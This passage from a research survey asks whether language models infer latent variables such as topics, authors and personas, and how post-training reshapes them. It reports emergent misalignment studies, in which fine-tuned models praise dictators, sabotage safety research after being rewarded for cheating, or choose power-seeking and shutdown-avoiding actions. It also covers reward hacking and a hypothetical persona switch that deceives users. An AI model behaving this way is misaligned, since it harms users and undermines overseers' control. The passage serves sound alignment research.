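Training clearly adds information about topics, since the probe does much worse on the untrained network. But the probe recovers topics no better from Llama 2 than from the smallest GPT-2, even though Llama 2 has more than 50 times as many parameters and predicts text far better. LDA's topics seem to account for little of what larger models learn, though the scores may also be near a ceiling because LDA's own estimates are noisy. Early layers did as well as late ones, and BERT, which fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one, did almost as well. We would expect these results if the probe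 mostly detects which words have occurred.

An experiment on synthetic data supports that suspicion. Zhang and colleagues generated 100-word documents from an LDA model with five topics, trained a small transformer on them and probed it for each document's true topic mixture. In the easiest setting, the probe found the main topic in 83% of documents, against 87% for LDA. A table of word vectors, trained together with the probe and without any language model, reached 86%. In the hardest setting, the table reached 79% and the transformer 71%. The transformer still contributed something, because probes did poorly when the test documents came from a different topic model than the transformer's training data. But for natural text, the only baseline was the untrained GPT-2, so we don't know how well trained word vectors alone would do.

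Zhang and colleagues concede that LDA's topics are unlikely to match those a language model uses. Because the probe is trained to predict a single topic mixture for each document, the experiment can't show whether the model represents a posterior over mixtures or only a best guess.

### Tasks

For Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, the latent is the task that a prompt sets, including its format. It is a continuous variable, unlike the concepts of Xie and colleagues. They estimate one value of it for each task and use that value to choose examples:

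1. Add ten new tokens to the model's vocabulary for each task, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. Freeze the model and train only the vectors of the new tokens, so that the model predicts the right label when the tokens precede a review. (For some tasks, train it to predict the text from the label instead.)
2. Append the tokens to each candidate example and compute the probability that the model gives them, relative to the tokens of other tasks.
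3. Put the four highest-scoring candidates in the prompt, for this model or any other.

The rule follows from Bayes' rule if all tasks have the same prior probability and the examples $e_1, \dots, e_k$ are independent given the task:

$$p(\theta \mid e_1, \dots, e_k) \;\propto\; \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(\theta \mid e_i)$$

The examples that individually point most strongly to the task then also do so together.

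Wang and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to choose from 100 candidates for each of eight classification datasets, and gave the chosen examples to eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Accuracy was on average 12.5% higher, in relative terms, than with random examples. The gain disappeared when they replaced the learned tokens with random ones from the ordinary vocabulary. They also tried GSM8K, a set of math word problems, with 200 test questions:

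| Model | Random examples | Most similar examples | Chosen with GPT-2 XL | Chosen with Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% | 19.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 17.0% | 18.3% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.2% | 53.5% | 52.9% | 54.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.5% | 78.1% | 80.4% | 81.2% |

The selection rule works, though some of these differences amount to only a few questions. It is much less clear that the rule works because the models infer a latent task. The survey by Zhou and colleagues describes several rival accounts of in-context learning, in which the network does something like gradient descent on the examples, or uses attention heads that copy earlier patterns. Clear, representative examples should help under any of these accounts. The chosen examples also differed from the others in ordinary ways, with more step-by-step deduction in the math examples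 and longer, more complex text in the film review examples.

The score isn't quite a posterior either. Training uses the new tokens only as inputs, while the selection rule uses their probabilities as outputs. GPT-2 can compute these probabilities because it uses the same vectors for inputs and outputs, but nothing in the training makes them match $p(\theta \mid e_i)$. The score is closer to a measure of similarity between the model's activations and the learned vectors.

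One result conflicts with the theory, which implies that a model given the true task latent should do at least as well as one that has to infer it from examples. Llama 2 7B solved 19.3% of the math problems with the chosen examples. With the learned tokens and no examples, it solved 15.2% according to the paper's table, but less than 4% according to its text. The theorem is about classification, and the gap is only eight questions if the table is right, but the tokens seem at best an incomplete version of the latent. Tang and colleagues' interventions on Llama-3-8B are more direct evidence that models represent tasks, since changing a small subspace often changed which relation the model applied.

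### Authors and characters

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, proposes that the latent is the state of mind of whoever wrote the text. An author has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, forms an intention $I$ to communicate something, and produces an utterance $U$:

$$p(U) = \sum_{B, D, I} p(B, D)\; p(I \mid B, D)\; p(U \mid I)$$

In terms of the decomposition, $p(B, D)$ is the prior and the other two factors make up the conditional mapping. Andreas claims that the language models of 2022 sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of these states, and that these representations then influence the text the models generate.

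The simplest demonstration uses a toy encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both, even where the two conflict. Each article lists ten propositions from a single author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles without author labels, and a linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. This is about the highest accuracy possible. If each token is one proposition, and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, a type O author has a 1 in 16 chance of listing five propositions from the same set, so even an ideal observer would misjudge one article in 48, or about 2%.

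As with the coins, though, a probe could read the author's type from the forecast alone, because an observer who has seen only A propositions expects more A propositions. Andreas's intervention is better evidence, because starting the network from the average activations for type A articles made it write as a type A author 89% of the time, up from 31%.

Andreas also describes a case with real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found that a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive. Fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network generated.

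Some alignment researchers go further and describe a network like GPT as a *simulator*. They compare it to the laws of physics, which govern how everything behaves but have no goals. The characters in the generated text, which they call *simulacra*, can have goals. One network can produce characters with opposite aims in the same scene and stop producing them when the scene ends. This is largely a choice of description, but it implies that a model's apparent knowledge and aims should vary with the prompt. Andreas reports an example from TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer online is wrong. Models answered about 38% of the questions truthfully with a standard prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions.

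If the latent variable is who is writing, "who" needs a definition. One proposal is that a persona is any distinct process that generates text, if knowing the process helps predict the tokens. An encyclopedia article and an academic paper would then both count as personas. Its proposer later narrowed the definition to humanlike or agentic processes, because the original would also count an automated weather report. The broad definition also excludes very little, because nearly any property of a document helps a bit with prediction. *A Case for Model Persona Research* instead defines personas as collections of correlated propensities, which exist in the model because the traits occur together in pretraining data. The two definitions are not equivalent, because traits can be correlated without forming distinct types, as height and weight are.

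Evidence that models can identify individual authors became much stronger in 2026. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, none of which had been public. It also gave the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

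The models identified familiar authors far more often than unfamiliar ones. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, but of none of the 91 stories by unknown authors. A familiar author might have a higher prior probability, or the model might have learned that author's conditional mapping better. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. More reasoning helped mainly with less familiar people. Raising Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its accuracy from 8% to 38% for Reddit users it rated as slightly familiar, but only from 88% to 89% for very familiar ones.

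As in the film task, a correct answer to a direct question doesn't show that the model uses this knowledge to predict the next token. Authors also tend to write about particular subjects, so a model may recognise a reviewer partly by the topic.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports a related pattern for personas that a prompt assigns to a model. Under each persona, the model was best at recognising text it had written under that persona, and claimed such text with an average probability of 0.78. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show how the recognition works. Models can also misjudge an author's broader traits, as six frontier models did with an author's age in the case study *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026). However, the case ran against stereotype, and a good Bayesian would also misjudge some atypical authors.

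### Facts behind many documents

A topic or an author may belong to a single document, but a fact about the world affects many. Write $\phi$ for such a fact and $z_i$ for the latent of document $i$:

$$p\big(x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(N)}\big) = \sum_{\phi} p(\phi) \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{z_i} p(z_i \mid \phi)\; p\big(x^{(i)} \mid z_i, \phi\big)$$

A trained network can infer $z_i$ from the prompt without changing its weights, but the inference doesn't carry over to other prompts. If the evidence for $\phi$ is scattered over many training documents, the network has to learn it by changing its weights, which affects how it processes every later prompt.

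Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models can infer a latent variable from evidence spread across training documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on documents that each gave the distance or direction between a city with a made-up name, such as "City 50337", and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single document identified the made-up city. When the models were later asked what City 50337 was, with no distances in the prompt, they named the right city 56% of the time. They could also answer questions about its country and food.

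In another task, each document recorded one flip of a named coin. Distinguishing a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models had to combine many documents. They didn't state the bias very accurately, but for 22 of 24 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models, the probabilities the model gave to the two values were enough to tell which coin it had trained on.

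Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt, without letting it reason in text. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task, and essentially failed on the cities and coins tasks. The comparison favours fine-tuning, which used thousands of documents, and they did not optimise the prompts. Still, going from 10 to 200 documents in the prompt made little difference. Inferring a latent variable from documents in the prompt evidently doesn't use the same ability as inferring it through fine-tuning.

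The derivation from log loss explains why a network should infer the latent of the document it is reading, but not the result with the cities. To predict distances, a network needs some representation of where City 50337 is, but connecting that place with the word "Paris" doesn't lower the loss on any training document. The most plausible explanation is that the easiest change to the weights reuses what the network has already learned about Paris. If so, the result depends more on how networks generalise than on Bayes' rule.

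A third task comes closest to testing whether a model can report its own prior. Each document contained three input–output pairs from one of two unnamed functions, such as $x - 1$ and $3x$. The choice of function is the document's latent variable, and the two functions are the only values with any prior probability. The fine-tuned models matched the training distribution almost perfectly. They did better than the baseline but still poorly when asked to pick the two functions from a list, so a network can predict according to a prior that it mostly fails to report.

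Inference through the weights can also go wrong. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied five language models and attribute both correct and false deductions from new facts to a single mechanism, which associates concepts whether or not one causes the other. Such associations could produce some of the successes above without anything like a posterior over $\phi$. The reliability of a source may be another latent of this kind. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier findings that models learn more from a source when other training data support its claims.

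### One latent variable or many?

A single text can involve several of these latents. Marks and colleagues describe a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue it well, a model has to track what each character believes and wants, and what the author is trying to do. The author may also be more than one latent, because the prose and the ideas can come from different sources. Desai and colleagues included texts in which a person wrote up an AI model's ideas, and others in which a model wrote up a person's ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, Fable 5.2 identified the source of the prose with 94% accuracy and the source of the ideas with 97%.

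Latents can also change within a text, as when a news article turns from a storm to the election it delayed. LDA partly allows for this, because every word has its own topic, but it ignores the order of the topics. Hidden Markov models account for order, which is why Xie and colleagues combined one with a fixed concept for each document.

A single discrete latent per document can still represent all this if each value stands for a complete combination. But with 100 topics, 50 genres and 10,000 authors, there are 50 million combinations. If an article has five sections with a topic each, the topics alone can combine in 10 billion ways. No training set could reveal a separate conditional mapping for every combination. A model with separate latents has to learn only 10,150 values and how they combine, which makes it a far more plausible description of what a network could learn. (The small transformers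 that Shai and colleagues trained on five parallel processes also stored separate beliefs about each.)

Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, connect the idea of many latents to a common interpretability tool. A sparse autoencoder approximates an embedding $D$ as a sum of a few directions from a learned list, which often has well over a thousand entries. It looks for non-negative weights $a$ that minimise

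$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert D - Wa \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert a \rVert_1$$

where the columns of $W$ are the directions. Girrbach and Akata show that this amounts to finding the most probable weights under a continuous version of LDA, in which many small contributions from different topics add up to the embedding. On this reading, the directions are themes that combine to explain a document, and one shouldn't expect each of them to work as a separate control. But a penalty like the one on $a$ can always be read as a prior. The derivation therefore identifies the assumptions that fit the method, and leaves open whether a language model's embeddings satisfy them.

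## Does post-training change only the prior?

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the persona selection model in February 2026. In this model, post-training provides evidence about the character of the Assistant, the speaker who answers the user in a dialogue. The candidates are the characters that the network learned to simulate in pretraining, including real people, fictional villains and science-fiction robots. Each training episode raises the weight of the characters that would have given the response in that episode. The result is still a distribution over characters, so a later prompt can shift it again.

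In the decomposition, $z$ is the Assistant's character, and post-training replaces $p(z)$ with $p(z \mid \text{training episodes})$. Marks and colleagues' core claim is that post-training refines the Assistant "roughly within the space of existing personas", which leaves room for other changes. Separability follows instead from a stricter view they discuss, on which fine-tuning simply conditions the pretrained distribution on the training episodes. They find that view somewhat too strong for the evidence.

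Some of their evidence comes from odd generalisations. A model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. They also point to behaviour that post-training is unlikely to have taught. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentions "our ancestors" when it explains why humans crave sugar. Claude Opus 4, when its reasoning was started with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock goal of dangerous AI in stories. Inside Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature is active both when the model faces an ethical dilemma and when it reads about a character who faces one.

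"The Persona Selection Model" raises two main doubts about its own account. Post-training might give a language model goals of its own, beyond those of any character it simulates, and longer, more intensive reinforcement learning might make future models less like personas. The paper reports no noticeable decline in the account's usefulness as a guide even though post-training grew substantially in 2025, but it offers this only as an impression.

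### Reward as reweighting

For one common form of post-training, we can calculate what happens to the prior and the mapping. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward $r(x)$ scores each text, and developers train the network's distribution $\pi$ to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

The second term penalises moving away from the pretrained distribution $p$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible distribution is

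$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving this equation for the reward gives $r(x) = \beta \log(\pi^*(x)/p(x)) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting that into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is a constant, and the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the optimum would put all its probability on the text with the highest reward.

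Their prior is over whole texts, though, and not over characters. To see what happens to the characters, write $p(x)$ as a mixture and let $w(z) = \mathbb{E}[e^{r(x)/\beta} \mid z]$ be the average exponentiated reward of the texts that $z$ produces:

$$\pi^*(x) = \sum_z \underbrace{\frac{p(z)\, w(z)}{Z}}_{\text{new prior}} \; \underbrace{\frac{p(x \mid z)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}{w(z)}}_{\text{new mapping}}$$

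The first factor sums to one over $z$ and the second sums to one over $x$, so they are a proper prior and mapping. The mapping stays the same only if, for each $z$, every text it can produce has the same reward. Nearly all rewards depend on the text itself, so they change both the prior and the mapping.

Suppose careful and careless authors are equally common, and that careful authors write safe code 95% of the time and careless authors 50% of the time. The reward multiplies the weight of safe code by 4. Then $w$ is $0.95 \times 4 + 0.05 = 3.85$ for the careful author and $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 = 2.5$ for the careless one.

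| | Careful author | Careless author |
|---|---|---|
| Share before training | 50% | 50% |
| Share after training | 61% | 39% |
| Safe code before training | 95% | 50% |
| Safe code after training | 99% | 80% |

Overall, the share of safe code rises from 72.5% to 91.3%. If only the authors' shares had changed, it would have reached 77.3%, so the new prior accounts for about a quarter of the improvement. A stronger reward widens the gap between the prior's contribution and the rest, because the careful author's share never exceeds 66% while both authors approach 100% safe code.

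The persona selection model describes a different calculation because it treats the Assistant as one character who wrote all the training episodes. Ten pieces of safe code by the same author are about 600 times as probable if that author is the careful one rather than the careless one ($1.9^{10} \approx 613$). This is strong evidence that the Assistant is the careful author, but it doesn't change how often the careless author writes safe code. One could distinguish the two cases by prompting the trained model with a file that clearly comes from the careless author. The model should continue with safe code 50% of the time if only the prior has changed, and 80% of the time if training has reweighted individual texts.

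Even this test requires first deciding what counts as a separate character. If "careless author on a good day" and "careless author on a bad day" are separate characters, the reward is constant for each of them and only the prior changes. *R$^2$A* (2026) splits a model's behaviour into persona selection and persona realization, but notes that such a split is functional and need not correspond to separate modules. The formula also describes only the optimum. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't explain why, in actual training runs, reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the pretrained model.

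### Narrow training, broad effects

Betley and colleagues reported the insecure-code result in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. The persona selection model explains it as a shift in the prior. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and that it then praised dictators and recommended crimes. The model, GPT-4o, gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a pre-registered set of 48.

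Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They produced broad misalignment by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and also by reinforcement learning on the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so they suggest that training draws on a representation the model already has. Some of the retrained o3-mini models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

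Critics of the persona selection model object that it could have explained the opposite result, a model that stayed well-behaved, just as well, because most people who write insecure code are unskilled rather than malicious. Defenders reply that the theory should be judged on how behaviour changed from before fine-tuning, and that the examples insert vulnerabilities for no apparent reason, which suggests malice or sarcasm more strongly than ordinary sloppy code does. This is a reasonable defence, but the direction of the effect was known before anyone wrote the theory down, and its size is harder to explain. If each of 6,000 examples were only 1% more probable under a malicious character, together they would favour that character by more than $10^{25}$ to one. Yet the model usually answered normally. Either the character it adopted is only occasionally malicious, or fine-tuning gives each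 example much less weight than Bayes' rule would.

The finding may also be less robust than these studies suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports inducing misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but argues that the effect may partly reflect artefacts of the datasets and the choice of evaluation. It found no stable internal signature, since the representations drifted back and forth whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

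### Changing what the data imply

A Bayesian account also predicts that training on insecure code will have little broad effect if the user asked for the code. If a malicious author writes insecure code unasked half the time and a helpful one does so 5% of the time, an unrequested insecure program raises the odds of malice tenfold, but a requested one barely changes them.

Betley and colleagues had found that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the training data presented the insecure code as material for a security course. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a general method. They put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and tested it without the instruction. The model still learned to write insecure code, but it was much less misaligned than after ordinary fine-tuning.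 A similar instruction that didn't mention the bad behaviour did not reduce misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the data less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the network to change in general.

Marks and colleagues describe a similar result from reinforcement learning. Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks made it sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but asking for the cheating during training prevented this. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues also eliminated the broad misalignment by training a model on documents that broke the link between cheating and bad character. This is perhaps the best evidence for the inference account, because the later training still rewarded cheating and only what cheating implied about character had changed.

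Other results fit the theory less well. Tan and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by training models on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The theory can explain this by saying that such tastes suggest an edgy or contrary character, but then it is hard to know what results it would have ruled out. They also found that the instruction "You write insecure code", given at test time, could still bring out broad misalignment in the models they had protected. This suggests that training had still changed those models, and that the change was partly tied to a context.

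Nadaf failed to reproduce the effect of context in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% of the time after fine-tuning on the same code with an educational framing. The first step of training did push the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the code had no educational framing, as expected. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect common to both datasets, and a step of training on ordinary chat pushed the model in the same direction even more strongly than a step on insecure code.

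### Persona features

If fine-tuning selects an existing character, the model's activations should already contain traces of that character before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues looked for such traces with a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. Of its 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 that became most active after fine-tuning on bad data and tested the effect of adding each one to the activations. Ten strongly affected misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, normally activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

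The change was also easy to reverse. After another 120 examples of secure code, the misaligned model gave almost no misaligned answers, and a similar amount of good health advice worked nearly as well. We would expect this if the bad data had mostly changed how much weight the model gave to characters it already had. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. This narrow habit evidently remained after the good character returned, so fine-tuning must have changed more than the choice of character.

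Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did similar experiments on four open-weight models. Adding a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for text related to these features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on those questions afterwards.

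Nadaf ran the most direct intervention. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. The differences between the activations gave a small "persona" subspace for each of four subjects, and the four subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones. Removing the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the persona subspace to a model without fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

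This is good evidence that the broad effect depends on a structure that existed before the fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence that the structure represents a prior over characters, because the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Nadaf also extracted the subspace from a model that had already been post-trained, so it need not come from pretraining. He contrasts the inference account with an *accumulation* account, in which training changes whatever directions serve the narrow task, and some of these happen to affect other behaviour. One result favours the inference account. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects produced more broad misalignment than he could explain by adding up separate effects, as one would expect if bad advice on many subjects is better evidence of a bad character than bad advice on one.

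The type of fine-tuning data also matters. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers that a model had written in an "evil" character. This left general knowledge intact but caused far more misalignment than fine-tuning on incorrect advice, which caused almost none. However, the evil answers were openly malicious, so a model that only imitated their tone would show the same pattern.

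### Holding the character fixed

These experiments mostly show that the prior changes. To find out whether the mapping changes too, researchers have to specify the character and compare the model's behaviour before and after training. Costa and Vicente (2026) did roughly this in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They had models from four families, including GPT-4o and Qwen3.5, each play 100 characters and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, before and after fine-tuning on insecure code.

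After harmful fine-tuning, the answers of a character named in the prompt moved to the extremes. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of answers before fine-tuning and 73% afterwards. The same character also became less consistent when a question was repeated. These answers should have stayed the same if fine-tuning had changed only which character the model adopts by default. Costa and Vicente argue that harmful fine-tuning damages the machinery that represents characters, possibly in addition to changing the weight given to each character. General knowledge showed no detectable loss, and GPT-4o still followed a similar answer format perfectly in a neutral lookup task.

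Fine-tuning on secure code had some of the same effects, raising GPT-4o's extreme answers to 48%. Much of the damage therefore comes from fine-tuning in general, which does not help the separability claim. One could reply that a short description doesn't fully determine a character, or that a darker Assistant is now playing the 100 roles crudely. The second reply would keep the prior-shift account, but only by adding another latent variable between the prompt and the answer.

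*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) reports that ordinary post-training also changes how models respond to a stated persona. A model can become more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to one attribute. For OLMo-3, a separate adjustment for each attribute and task gave clearly better predictions than a single adjustment for all of them.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) ran a subtler test in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, using five models with different architectures. They fine-tuned the models on unsafe medical advice, among other data, and compared the rate of unsafe answers about medicine with the rate on other subjects. After a standard transformation of the rates, nearly all the runs for a given pair of subjects fell along one line, regardless of the model, learning rate or amount of training. For medicine and home repairs,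 the line explained 97% of the variance. A single shift of weight from a safe character to an unsafe one would produce this pattern, because both rates would depend on the size of that shift.

The pattern didn't hold when they trained only three of a model's layers. For the same pair of subjects, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training late layers could teach a model to give unsafe medical advice with much less effect on its other advice. So two models can be equally unsafe on medicine but differ on home repairs, which one shift of weight between two fixed characters can't explain. A third character, reckless only about medicine, could explain it, but then the prior would need a character for every pattern of transfer. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

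### Changing the prior before post-training

If post-training selects among characters from the pretraining data, developers could add better characters to that data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. One model was trained on the ordinary data. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI. For two more, they added synthetic news articles, stories and papers, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly.

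They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one that would help it gain power or avoid shutdown. Only some of the 4,174 questions had matching synthetic documents.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
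| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same post-training, on about 2 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on documents about well-behaved AI. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well. Adding them lowered scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points.

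These effects are large, but they were measured on simple two-way choices by small models, with one training run each. It is less clear that they are changes to a prior. Tice and colleagues define the "alignment prior" as the distribution of behaviours a model draws from when it acts as a particular persona. If the latent is "AI assistant", that distribution is part of the conditional mapping. It is a prior only if the latent is the kind of AI that the assistant is.

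One result is hard to explain if post-training only shifts the prior. After post-training, the model pretrained on text about misbehaving AI was less misaligned than the ordinary model, although the same post-training evidence should have left it with more weight on bad characters. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, which would be an effect on what the network can represent.

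Pretraining on good examples also failed to protect the models against emergent misalignment. This is less surprising on a Bayesian view, because even if pretraining makes a bad character 100 times less probable, seven fine-tuning examples that each favour it by two to one are enough to cancel that reduction, and the usual fine-tuning sets contain thousands.

### Skills and behaviour with no model in the corpus

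Some of what assistants do has no precedent in the pretraining data. No person or fictional robot there used Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, so reweighting those characters wouldn't produce it. Marks and colleagues accept this and say the network learns a new fact about the Assistant, that this character knows the syntax. That keeps the Assistant a character but gives up a fixed mapping from characters to text, and critics ask why training couldn't change a character's inclinations in the same way as its skills. The formula for reinforcement learning also allows new skills, but it reweights texts without specifying who would write them. If the pretrained model gives a correct tool call a probability of $10^{-12}$, a reward of about 28 times $\beta$ brings it to even odds.

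How much post-training teaches from scratch is an open question. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to gain the ability to solve hard chess puzzles. They also cite work that found features specific to post-trained models, including some for refusals, but these made up less than 1% of all features.

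The most striking counterexample that Marks and colleagues themselves report involves a coin flip. They wrote a user's message in which the flip would decide the Assistant's task, with heads meaning a harmless probability problem and tails a script for poisoning a city's water supply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's text, it put 88% on heads and 1% on tails, and it favoured the preferred task in other versions too. The pretrained model it was built from typically gave about even odds. The user is speaking here, and the Assistant's character shouldn't affect how a coin lands. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or that the model now predicts stories in which events go the Assistant's way. On either explanation, post-training has changed predictions well outside the dialogue turns it was meant to shape.

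Even if post-training changed only how likely the model is to simulate each character, the resulting behaviour could belong to no single character. In one of their examples, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to speak as Bob when the Olympics come up and as Alice on every other subject. The user would then be deceived even though Bob would be telling the truth.

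## When do transformers predict well without a shared latent variable?

If several predictions depend on one latent variable, evidence about that variable should change all of them. After two heads in a row, the two-coin forecaster's probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.765 for the next toss and every later one. Some transformers fit their training data closely but fail tests of this kind. They apply what they learned to one type of prompt but not to another type that depends on the same fact.

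### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Each tested fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, either always name first or always description first, although the training data also included other facts in both orders. When the description came first in training, the largest model gave the right name for 96.7% of new prompts containing the description. When prompts reversed the training order, accuracy was at most 0.1%, and the correct name was not consistently more likely than a random name. The differences in log-probability between the two were −0.19, −0.70 and +0.28 in three runs. Neither larger models nor a larger dataset helped.

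A shared latent variable predicts something very different. Write $\phi$ for the fact of who composed what. The forecast for the reversed prompt is

$$p(\text{name} \mid \text{work}, \text{data}) = \sum_\phi p(\phi \mid \text{data})\; p(\text{name} \mid \text{work}, \phi)$$

Suppose there are 30 composers with one work each, all pairings are equally likely at first, and 90% of statements are correct, whether the composer or the work comes first. The rest name a random wrong partner. A single sentence that starts with Hawthorne and ends with *Abyssal Melodies* raises the probability of that pairing from 1/30 to 0.9. The probability of Hawthorne's name after "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is" rises from 1/30 to 0.81. That is about 124 times the probability of any other name, a difference of 4.8 in log-probability.

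The decomposition can account for any failure to generalise if we add a separate latent for each type of prompt. Here, one latent would cover sentences that begin with the name and another would cover sentences that begin with the description. If the two are independent in the prior, sentences of the first kind leave the posterior over the second latent unchanged, so the model's failure follows from Bayes' rule. Adding latents in this way eventually produces the trivial decomposition, which has a latent value for every document. Saying that a model has inferred a fact is informative only if the fact connects different predictions.

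Independent latents can also be the wrong prior for the training data. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on 20,000 invented facts. It saw 19,800 in both orders and 200 in one order only. The transformer correctly answered close to 0% of the reversed questions about those 200, although a Bayesian would have concluded from the other 19,800 that facts of this kind hold in both directions. Gemma-3 4B, an open model from 2025, did no better after ordinary fine-tuning on invented facts in natural language.

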